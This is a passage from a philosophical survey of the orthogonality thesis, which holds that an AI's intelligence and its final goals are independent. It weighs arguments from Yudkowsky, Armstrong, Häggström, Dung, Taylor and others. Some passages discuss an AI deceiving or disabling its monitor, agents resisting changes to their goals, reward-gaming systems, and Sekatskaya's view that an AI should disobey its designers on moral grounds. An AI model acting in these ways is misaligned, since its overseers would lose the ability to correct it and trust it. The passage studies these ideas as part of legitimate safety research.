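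Another reply, in the comments on Armstrong's draft, is that a denier has to believe less than the list suggests. Each entry would be an extraordinary thing to believe about a goal chosen in advance, but the denier only has to believe it about *some* goal. Suppose there were 1,000 goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being out of reach. The chance that at least one was out of reach would be over 99.99%, but the chance that 100 or more were would be practically zero. A single unreachable goal would refute a thesis about every goal without exception, but Bostrom's "more or less" allows for scattered failures. To refute his thesis, a denier therefore needs a common cause that puts many goals out of reach together. The list does not rule out such a cause, but it shows that the cause would have to prevent every designer from succeeding by any method.

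### The paid paperclip maker

Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips defines the strong form of the thesis, and it also provides an argument for it:

1. If aliens paid enough for paperclips, people could work out how to make a great many.
2. The reasoning that would tell them how does not depend on why they want the paperclips.
3. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way and do at least as well.

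The first premise is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky adds that the paid workers would still grow food and eat, because they would see that starving workers make fewer paperclips. They could pursue a simple goal and still think intelligently.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. A paid worker still has all the other human motives, and some of them may be useful. Curiosity, for example, might lead someone to study electromagnetism with no application in mind and discover a better way to make wire. An agent that cared only about paperclips might never look. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better strategy for making paperclips than the agent does. If open-ended research would lead to more paperclips, an agent that can estimate this at least as well as the critic will do the research.

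This reply works well for an agent that can already judge what research is worth. It is weaker for an agent that is still learning, which might need built-in curiosity to develop that judgment. The argument supports the strong form of the thesis for finished agents, but it does not show that every goal is equally good at helping an agent reach that stage.

Armstrong uses threats to make a similar argument about machines that people could build. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard to carry out the gunman's detailed orders, and the threat does not change their intelligence. He proposes an AI with the same arrangement inside it, in which a human-level component values its own survival above all and a simple monitor punishes or erases it if some measure of the chosen goal stops improving. The whole system then pursues whatever the monitor measures, even though the monitor has very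 little intelligence.

The capable component of such a machine still has survival as its final goal, so it has a reason to disable or deceive the monitor if it can. Armstrong makes the speculative suggestion that a human-like component would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, and that the monitor would then be unnecessary. The design is a plausible way to direct a human-level AI towards many goals, but it is less convincing for an AI much more capable than its monitor.

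### Planning with questions of fact

A more general argument supports the second premise of the paid paperclip argument. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only two kinds of question: how many paperclips an action would lead to, and which action would lead to many. Both are questions of fact. If an agent can answer questions of fact without first deciding what is good, it can plan for paperclips without valuing anything else.

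The argument resembles Hume's separation of reason from desire but assumes less. It requires only that an agent can settle a large class of factual questions by observation and by reasoning from other facts, not that values can never be derived from facts. Someone can find out that the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser rewriting its own code can predict how many paperclips the new code would produce without judging whether the code is justified.

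Armstrong makes a closely related argument about oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal $G$. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then take the action that best served $G$. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal $G$. Someone who denies the thesis must hold that oracles are impossible, or that they would stop working when connected to an AI with the wrong goal. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, so it would be odd if that ability were available only for certain ends. This argument supports Armstrong's fallback claim about agents that people could build, provided they can build an oracle.

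*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason to doubt that factual reasoning is so independent of goals. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. No agent can investigate everything, and its values direct its attention. This is compatible with an intelligent paperclip maximiser, which would attend to facts that matter for paperclips. The objection is stronger against replacing an existing agent's goal. A machine that had only ever learned to care for patients would know a lot about medicine but little about making paperclips, and giving it a new goal would not supply the missing knowledge.

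A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond some level. This meant skill at solving confused problems that nobody knows how to formalise, and deciding how to make decisions might be one of them. If the same skill also reliably led agents to one particular goal, all sufficiently capable agents would share that goal. Armstrong asked why anyone should expect this link, since the suggestion would seem arbitrary if "mathematical" replaced "philosophical". He said nobody knows enough about philosophical reasoning to rule the link out or to call it likely. The commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong, and neither had a way to settle the probability.

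### Why an agent would protect its goal

An intelligent paperclip maximiser might be possible, but it might soon stop wanting to make paperclips. One commenter on the draft thought a critic of the thesis only had to claim that an agent could start with almost any goal but would drift towards the right one as soon as its values could change at all.

Yudkowsky's reply uses the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects that taking it would lead to murders. He considers that bad and refuses. In general:

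1. An agent chooses between actions by its present goal.
2. Changing that goal is itself an action, and the agent can usually foresee that a future self with another goal would do less for the present one.
3. So the agent will usually avoid changing its goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is, and a thousand if it rewrites itself to care about the welfare of all sapient beings. Its future self might be happy with the second outcome, but the present agent chooses by the number of paperclips, so it stays as it is.

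*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues formally that agents with utility functions over their histories would not choose to modify those functions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) identify when this kind of result holds. They find that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. An agent that did not anticipate the consequences could change its goal by accident while trying to make its code faster. An agent that evaluated the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could do well by adopting a trivially easy goal. High intelligence might help an agent anticipate consequences, but how it evaluates the future depends on its design.

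Even an agent that meets both conditions can have reasons to change. Bostrom lists four:

- It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, so that others could verify the change and trust it in deals.
- Others might care what its goals are, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them.
- It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- It might delete part of a complicated utility function if storing that part costs more than it is likely to be worth.

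The forum writer erratio tests the Gandhi case in a similar way, asking whether Gandhi should take the pill if only he could stop a researcher about to complete an unfriendly AI. If taking it would prevent far more deaths than it caused, his present goal might favour the pill. The argument therefore predicts that agents will protect their goals by default, but not in every case. People sometimes change their goals willingly. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they do not particularly like children now. He suggests that they may already value becoming someone who loves a child in that way.

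Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. Abandoning the goal is not in itself such a failure, because once the goal is gone it no longer requires any means. This may be right about what rationality requires. But an agent that maximises expected utility, as the formula defines it, evaluates abandoning its goal while it still has that goal, and will not abandon it if it expects a worse result. It is an open question how closely real agents will follow the formula.

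Armstrong extends the argument from agents to their designers. If every superintelligence ended up with one of a few goals, a designer with a different goal would fail to build a superintelligence that shared it, even if the designer had been warned about this and tried everything to prevent it. He also asks why faulty designs should make goals converge, when accidents seem at least as likely to make them diverge.

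The simplest formulas for agents with unlimited computing power leave out self-modification, and Yudkowsky concedes that self-modification might in theory undermine orthogonality. He cites later work on "tiling agents", which can reason about themselves and build successors that share their goals. By early 2017, researchers had specified tiling agents that could be given any utility function, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time grows as $2^{2^n}$, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 takes about 18 billion billion. These agents are therefore existence proofs and not practical designs.

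Yudkowsky also reports a doubt raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a significant chance, though not the most likely case, that only some goals could stay stable in powerful, realistic agents. An AI that retrains parts of itself has to check that the new parts have the right goal, and this may be possible only for goals about its own inputs. Human-friendly goals might then be among those that can't stay stable. If Christiano is right, the strong form of the thesis is false, but for a reason that makes a safe AI harder to build.

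### The space of possible minds

Bostrom introduces the thesis by asking readers to imagine the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are almost identical in structure, so their minds sit close together in that space. All human minds form a small cluster within it. People who assume that any intelligent being would share some familiar motive are generalising from this cluster. Illustrators of old science-fiction magazines did the same when they drew insect-like monsters carrying off attractive women.

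Yudkowsky argues that if a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and the claim "some mind wants only paperclips" has that many chances to be true. He concludes that the space of possible minds is so large that it probably contains intelligent minds with almost any goal.

The argument is weak alone, because the same count would apply to any property. Yudkowsky himself calls it "exceptionally generic". Even a very large space can't contain an impossible combination. There are infinitely many computer programs, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none of them can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Critics of the thesis say that some combinations of intelligence and goals are also impossible. The size of the space is a good reason to distrust intuitions drawn from human beings, but the case for logical possibility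 has to come from the search argument and from examples like AIXI.

### The range of human motives

Armstrong's evidence from human beings is more concrete. Humans have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and crowds who enjoyed public executions. Among eminent scientists, he describes Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and he lists a few who did real evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. He argues that if people can build human-level AI, they could build one with any goal a human being has ever had. The most direct way would be to make a digital copy of the brain of someone who had that goal.

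Armstrong then extends the range of possible goals. Developers could reward an AI modelled on a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They could combine two agents into one that pursues a compromise between their goals, or build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans, as some vengeful people already try to do. More speculatively, they might take a mind devoted to saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He concludes that people could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand.

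A list of notable people can show that intelligence does not rule out cruelty, but showing that the two are unrelated would take a representative sample. Some of these people's motives may also not be final goals. A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that some serial killers dislike their compulsion and that some people with strong fetishes would be happy to lose them. Armstrong answered that an existence argument needs only some genuine examples. Another commenter asked whether everyone might ultimately be seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, noting that heroin can draw people with very different lives towards the same end. If everyone were, saints and killers would differ only in their instrumental goals, and human history would provide examples of only one final goal.

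Even if human final goals vary widely, human intelligence varies much less than the thesis requires. The evidence therefore supports the fallback claim for AIs near the human level, but it applies to superintelligence only when combined with the arguments about oracles and goal stability.

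## Objections from reason and moral knowledge

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis treat reasoning as a means of reaching goals. Critics often reply that an agent can also find out by reasoning which goals are worth having. If they are right, a machine whose reasoning far exceeds any human's might work out that paperclips are not worth much, and pursue something else.

An objection of this kind could refute the weak form of the thesis by showing that no highly intelligent agent can have bad goals. It could refute only the strong form by showing that such agents can exist but must be defective. Or it could leave both forms intact but show that bad goals are less likely, which would weaken the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that argument requires only the premise that an AI's intelligence does not guarantee any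 particular final goal, such as human welfare or the moral good.

### Moral truths that motivate

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes how moral truth could reform a paperclip maximiser:

1. Moral realism is true: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.
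3. Moral internalism is true: an agent that knows what morality requires is thereby moved to do it.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Häggström calls the combination of the first three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it is true. If it were, even the weak form of the thesis would fail, because no highly intelligent agent could keep pursuing a bad goal.

The argument that agents protect their goals would not defend the thesis against this objection. Häggström once told the biologist Patrik Lindenfors that an AI that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been to make paperclips until something better came along. He now concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is false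 if the Tall Order is correct.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% favoured anti-realism. 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. If the two answers were independent, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable, but Dung says few philosophers in current debates deny that they are.

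In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, a version of his paper on the thesis, Armstrong leaves moral realism out of his defence. Philosophers disagree about both what it means and whether it is true, and he sees no way at present to settle the dispute by observation.

If Hume is right that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, the argument fails at its third step, because the belief that killing is wrong would stop an AI only if the AI also wanted to avoid doing wrong. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it.

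- **A stronger desire could win.** Even if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might want paperclips so much that this desire always prevails. This answers a version of internalism on which moral motives can be outweighed, but not Häggström's version, on which knowledge of morality compels action.
- **Intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs.** An agent could be superb at planning without ever forming them. A critic might answer that an AI has to understand morality to predict people, who often act on moral beliefs. But it could predict them by knowing what *they* think is right, just as a historian can work out which punishments a medieval court would have considered just.
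- **The system might have no beliefs or desires.** It could be so alien that nothing in it plays the role that beliefs and desires play in people, and still steer the world towards a goal. A commenter in the online discussion *Superintelligence 9* found this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as playing the same role.

Dung has a different reply. He accepts a strong version of internalism for the sake of argument, but says it would not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but feels no inclination to act on it. Internalists do not usually deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement. The amoralist may only be reporting what others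 call wrong, or may lack the concept. In the same way, a superintelligence could call killing wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

A defender of the Tall Order could answer that this AI is not fully intelligent because it does not recognize that killing really is wrong. But this gap need not make it worse at prediction or planning. It can still forecast which acts will cause suffering, which ones people will condemn, and how they will respond. Dung's reply therefore succeeds against internalism as philosophers usually defend it. The reply does not rule out the stronger claim that any mind good enough at prediction and planning will come to care about morality. But that is a claim about how minds work, and internalism's popularity among philosophers is not evidence for it.

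Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might not meet that condition, so this view does not threaten the thesis. At most it gives a reason to hope that AIs built to resemble people would be motivated by what they judged to be right.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is also hopeful rather than certain that AIs would share human moral values. Humans and AIs can agree on a mathematical proof despite their different natures, and she sees a "decent chance" that they would agree on moral values too if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. But she holds that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and can be blamed for doing so only because they had a choice. A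 free and intelligent agent could therefore know what is right and do something else, as the weak form of the thesis allows. Sekatskaya adds that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its designers if their instructions conflicted with moral truths it had discovered.

Even if internalism is false, moral discoveries could change an AI's behaviour if its developers gave it the motivation to act on them. A self-driving taxi told to go to the best restaurant in town has to find out which one that is, and will change its route if it learns that it was mistaken. The forum post *a testable approach to ai value alignment* points out that many goals people might give a superintelligence also describe something whose details the AI would have to discover, and that the orthogonality thesis does not say a rational agent can believe whatever it likes about those details. An AI that wanted to do what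 is right would act on moral truths as it learned them, provided that such truths exist and it can know them. This is compatible with the thesis, because the AI's goal would come from its developers and not from its intelligence.

Even if the Tall Order were true, humanity might not survive. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) where Bostrom considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, were true. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggested that people who could choose the AI's values might compromise by keeping the Milky Way and letting the AI convert the rest of the accessible universe.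 Under the Tall Order they would not have this choice. Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it.

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order should lower estimates of the risk from AI, but not to zero. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and that morality favours keeping people alive, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% otherwise, their overall estimate of the risk should be 8%. He also describes intermediate possibilities, following a suggestion by Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI that revises its goal could settle on almost any goal, whereas under the Tall Order it could settle on only one. If it could settle on any of a few dozen, developers would have less freedom than the thesis suggests, and would need to start the AI with a goal close enough to a good one.

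### The ability to reflect on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

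They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which means abilities like a human's but much greater in virtually every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If the meanings differ, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon doubt that general intelligence can be combined with every possible goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for moral reasons, so a mind that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do this too. This is an objection to the argument if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout.

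The argument could instead use instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence within its domain, but it is harmless because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a Go machine would have to look beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, as adults often do when they let a small child win a game. To them, it seems arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought but not the second.

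Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on any new ones it adopted. How often it would reflect on them is an open question and may depend on its design. He expects it to change its goals rarely, because it would judge any proposed new goal by the goals it already had.

Häggström also separates being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Häggström suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility" could be false in the same way for a Go machine, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. This reading is unconvincing, since a machine that understood people would know that Müller and Cannon meant something else. His better answer takes the sentence to mean that killing everyone would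 reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could agree and kill everyone anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

Dung makes the same point more generally. The thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, so a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone, and write the best papers on ethics, without wanting to do what it ought to do.

This also explains why the line between the two kinds of thought is not arbitrary. A Go machine has reason to think about anything beyond the board that affects its chances of winning, such as its power supply or the moral beliefs of people who might switch it off. Whether winning is worthwhile doesn't affect those chances, so the machine has no reason to dwell on the question, although it could answer if someone asked.

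Müller and Cannon considered whether a superintelligence might have moral insight without moral motivation. They thought that this would need substantial argument, and that anyone who assumed it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The second point seems mistaken, since an agent that knows what is right and pursues something else is a clear example of what the thesis allows. Müller and Cannon also considered rescuing the argument by assuming that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reflect on, but they complained that nobody had openly made or defended this assumption. Häggström answers that the argument does not need the assumption, and that people who doubt moral realism, as he does, discuss the merits of ethical positions all the time.

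The evidence from humans is harder to dismiss, because people do seem to reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung offers two replies. The first is to count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as people's final goals, since people do not reason their way out of these. But then friendship, knowledge and the welfare of one's children would not be final goals, though many people seem to value them for their own sake. The second is that AIs may differ from humans in this respect. That is enough to defend the possibility of a superintelligence with a fixed, bad goal, but it does not settle how closely the AIs that people build will resemble humans.

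Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence". Their objection therefore applies only to the inference from the thesis to risk, not to the thesis itself in its weak or strong form. If AIs revised their goals as people do, some might abandon bad ones, but perhaps too late to prevent harm. A machine playing Go, for example, might take over the world's computers long before it considered whether the game was worth playing.

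*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related doubt about the inference, arguing that we should not simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions only crudely. The paper describes asking a language model about a superintelligent computer whose sole aim is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a brilliant machine causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about motivation, because a model can give the right moral answer in conversation even if it would not act on it.

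### Whether moral learning can be left out

Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it would matter less if machines could not become highly intelligent without learning to care. Peter Railton (2020) explores this idea in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He suggests that moral sensitivity may share a root with the general ability to learn about the world, rather than being an extra component that designers could add to a finished intelligence and remove without loss. If so, removing it could seriously impair the rest of the system's problem-solving. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar claim about evolved intelligence.

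Railton's evidence comes partly from child development. An infant depends on the people around her more than on anything else, so learning how the world works includes learning how people behave. By nine months, infants can infer people's goals from their actions. Later they learn that other people can want different things and hold false beliefs. To predict people accurately, they have to represent situations from other people's points of view as well as their own. By age three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are unfair or cause unjustified harm. Railton compares this to language, which machines can learn from large amounts of text without a built-in grammar. Perhaps general learning methods could also pick out the morally relevant features of human life.

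Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to be bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as others. Manipulative people without these deficits can be intelligent and successful, but he argues that they exploit communities that people like them could not have built. Most human knowledge comes from communities whose members share what they learn. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much sooner if they pooled their data than if each car used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

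These observations support some parts of Railton's suggestion better than others. He uses "moral sensitivity" to mean both detecting morally relevant features and responding to them appropriately. He thinks that for an AI this could involve modelling other people's states of mind and giving their goals weight for their own sake. The studies of infants show why a good learner needs to model other people's minds, but a swindler also does this very well without giving their goals weight for their own sake. A single abnormality in brain development might cause both psychopaths' lack of concern and their poor planning, and a machine need not have that abnormality.

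The argument about communities is stronger, but the community need not include people. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would all want the same thing, so they could trust one another and pool their data without caring about anyone else. Sekatskaya, who thinks any intelligent social beings might adopt similar moral norms, says this depends on cooperation continuing to benefit both sides. She grants an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense once it no longer needed humans. But she thinks it might choose not to if it identified with its values, just as people would refuse a pill that would stop them caring about babies. The same reasoning explains Gandhi's refusal, and it gives an agent a reason to keep its goals whether they are good or bad.

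Dung notes that Railton's view is consistent with the thesis, because it concerns what is likely and does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Suppose that nine out of ten practical ways of training a superintelligence also made it care about people. Developers could still build an uncaring one by using the tenth, but the risk would be much lower than the thesis alone might suggest. Railton's connection would refute the strong form of the thesis only if it held for every design, so that any agent without moral concern was bound to think less well. Evidence from human beings cannot show that the connection holds for every design.

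According to Dung, a critic of the thesis must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. Developers can choose almost any rule for giving rewards, as long as rewards are not too rare, and the system can become excellent at earning them. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the much wider abilities of a superintelligence from almost any reward, and whether the same reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

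### Goals that no rational agent would have

Some philosophers argue that certain goals are irrational in themselves, however well an agent pursues them. The best-known example is from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. Parfit thinks the man's preference is plainly irrational. If a preference can be irrational without involving a factual mistake, then caring only about paperclips might be irrational too.

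Bostrom replies that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. Parfit's man might be irrational, but he can still predict, plan and choose means as well as anyone. He can compare surgeons, estimate the pain correctly and arrange the Tuesday appointment. More generally, Bostrom says, a fully rational agent might have to grasp and follow objective moral truths, but an agent could lack the faculty for this and still be highly intelligent in his sense.

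When Tuesday comes, however, Parfit's man cares about his pain in the normal way. On Monday he might pay £10 to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday pay another £10 to make it stop. An agent that predictably pays to undo its own decisions is not planning perfectly. But this defect arises because his preferences change during the week, not because their content is odd. An agent that *never* cared about Tuesday pain, even while feeling it, would have stranger preferences than Parfit's man, but they would be more consistent, so it would have no reason to pay the second time.

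A critic could object that good reasoning is a general ability, so a superintelligence that discovers truths of mathematics and logic, which it cannot see or touch, should also be able to discover which goals are worth pursuing. But mathematical errors lead to contradictions or failed plans, such as a bridge that collapses, which gives an agent a reason to correct them whatever its goals. A consistent preference for paperclips does not cause such failures. Parfit's case therefore does not count against either form of the thesis. It would lower the risk only if AIs were rational in his richer sense as well as intelligent.

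Other arguments aim to show that an immoral agent must contradict itself. The philosopher Alan Gewirth developed the most detailed of these in 1978. Roughly, an agent is supposed to reason as follows:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which others ought to respect.
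5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that all other such agents have the same right.

Gewirth concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) loosely describes it as an amended golden rule and notes that its derivation has been controversial for decades. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, argue that if Gewirth is right, the principle binds any AI that can reason and act with a purpose. They see this as a better basis for safety than training AIs to share human values, because such training may wear off as AIs develop, while they expect AIs to become only more rational.

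Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument and checked it by computer in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). Such a check can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalised, but not that every agent has to accept those premises.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A paperclip maximiser needs freedom to make paperclips, so it will want others to leave it alone and may take steps to ensure that they do. But it need not think they *ought* to leave it alone, just as a chess player may badly need to keep her queen without believing that her opponent has a duty not to capture it. If the maximiser never claims a right to freedom, consistency does not require it to grant others the same right.

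Arguments inspired by Immanuel Kant face a similar difficulty. Kant held that rational agents should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. A paperclip maximiser would want everyone to maximise paperclips, so its principle passes this test. Kant also held that rational agents must treat one another as ends and not merely as means. Some of his followers argue for this by saying that agents value their own rational agency and so must value it in others. But the maximiser values its own agency only as a means of making paperclips, so it has no similar reason to value anyone else's.

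If one of these arguments succeeded, every intelligent agent with an immoral goal would have to contradict itself or overlook what its own commitments implied. That would threaten the strong form of the thesis. The weak form could survive, since people with contradictory beliefs often plan very well. Such an argument would lower the risk from AI only if AIs also acted on its conclusion.

Kornai and colleagues call this last difficulty "Hume's problem". People often know that they should not have another slice of cheesecake and eat it anyway. An AI might likewise have one part that proves moral principles and another that learns by trial and error to pursue rewards, and its designers would have to decide which part controls the other. Kornai and colleagues do not claim to know the right arrangement, but propose trying out different ones in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems.

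## Objections from how minds are built and selected

Even if an agent cannot work out what to want by reasoning, its intelligence and goals might be related for other reasons. A goal has to be implemented in a mind's machinery, which changes as the mind becomes more capable. Minds also usually come from a process, such as evolution or training, that keeps some designs and discards others. Critics have used both facts to argue that some goals fit high intelligence much better than others. Most of them grant that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but object to the strong form of the thesis or to forecasts about real machines.

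### Neither orthogonal nor diagonal

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed the obliqueness thesis as a middle position between strong orthogonality and the diagonality thesis, Taylor's name for the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. According to the obliqueness thesis, becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

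Taylor mainly objects to the idea that an agent consists of beliefs, which improve with intelligence and converge on the truth, and a separate goal, which does not change. She thinks that much of what goes on in a real agent's mind is neither pure belief nor pure goal.

She also reads the strong form as a claim about the length of programs. If $K$ is the length of the shortest code for something, strong orthogonality implies roughly that

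$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal})$$

But a goal can reuse code that the intelligence needs anyway. Suppose a planner takes 10 million bits and already includes a routine that measures how wrong its predictions were. Specifying the goal "make fewer wrong predictions" from scratch might take 50,000 bits, but adding it to this planner might take only 100. Some combinations of intelligence and goals therefore take fewer bits than the two would take separately, and a search that favours short programs would find them more often. This does not show that agents with other goals are less capable. Yudkowsky's test for the strong form concerns capability, specifically whether an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can make at least as many as one that works for pay.

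### Limited thinkers and consistent preferences

In a complicated world, no real agent can weigh every outcome of every action, as the formula for expected utility requires. Taylor argues from this limit as follows:

1. Agents of low intelligence cannot have fully consistent preferences, because working them out takes too much computation.
2. Inconsistent preferences are costly, so highly intelligent agents will tend to get rid of them.
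3. So preferences change in a systematic way as intelligence increases.

The second premise rests on the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa and tea to coffee, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again. They are now three pennies poorer and have the drink they started with. An intelligent agent would notice the loss and revise at least one of the three preferences.

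This argument shows that preferences are not completely independent of intelligence, but it concerns only whether they are consistent, not what they are about. The drinker could end up liking any of the three drinks best, and a paperclip maximiser is as consistent as a staple maximiser. Taylor agrees, and uses this remaining freedom to argue against diagonality. She adds that the argument casts some doubt even on the weak form, since an agent with badly inconsistent preferences cannot be very intelligent. Bostrom's "more or less" seems to allow for that exception, because such preferences are hardly a goal that anyone could pursue.

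Taylor thinks that reflection also changes what people value. Someone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby might decide that distance makes no moral difference and start giving money to save children abroad. She finds it hard to explain this change as new information about a goal that stayed the same. The change may still depend on something the person already cared about, such as treating similar cases alike. A paperclip maximiser that already counts every paperclip equally has no similar inconsistency in its values to discover.

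### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor's next argument uses the fact that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 8 in rain and 2 in sun, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 6 in sun. A second person who thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but cares half as much about what happens in rain, would make the same choices.

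| Person | Choice | Value in rain | Value in sun | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (rain 1/2) | Umbrella | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| First (rain 1/2) | No umbrella | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Second (rain 2/3) | Umbrella | 4 | 2 | 10/3 |
| Second (rain 2/3) | No umbrella | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Both people take the umbrella, and the second person's expected values are exactly two-thirds of the first person's. The same thing happens whenever the probability of each state $s$ goes up by some factor $c(s)$ and the utilities in that state go down by the same factor. If $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, then

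$$\sum_s \frac{c(s)P(s)}{Z} \cdot \frac{U(a,s)}{c(s)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

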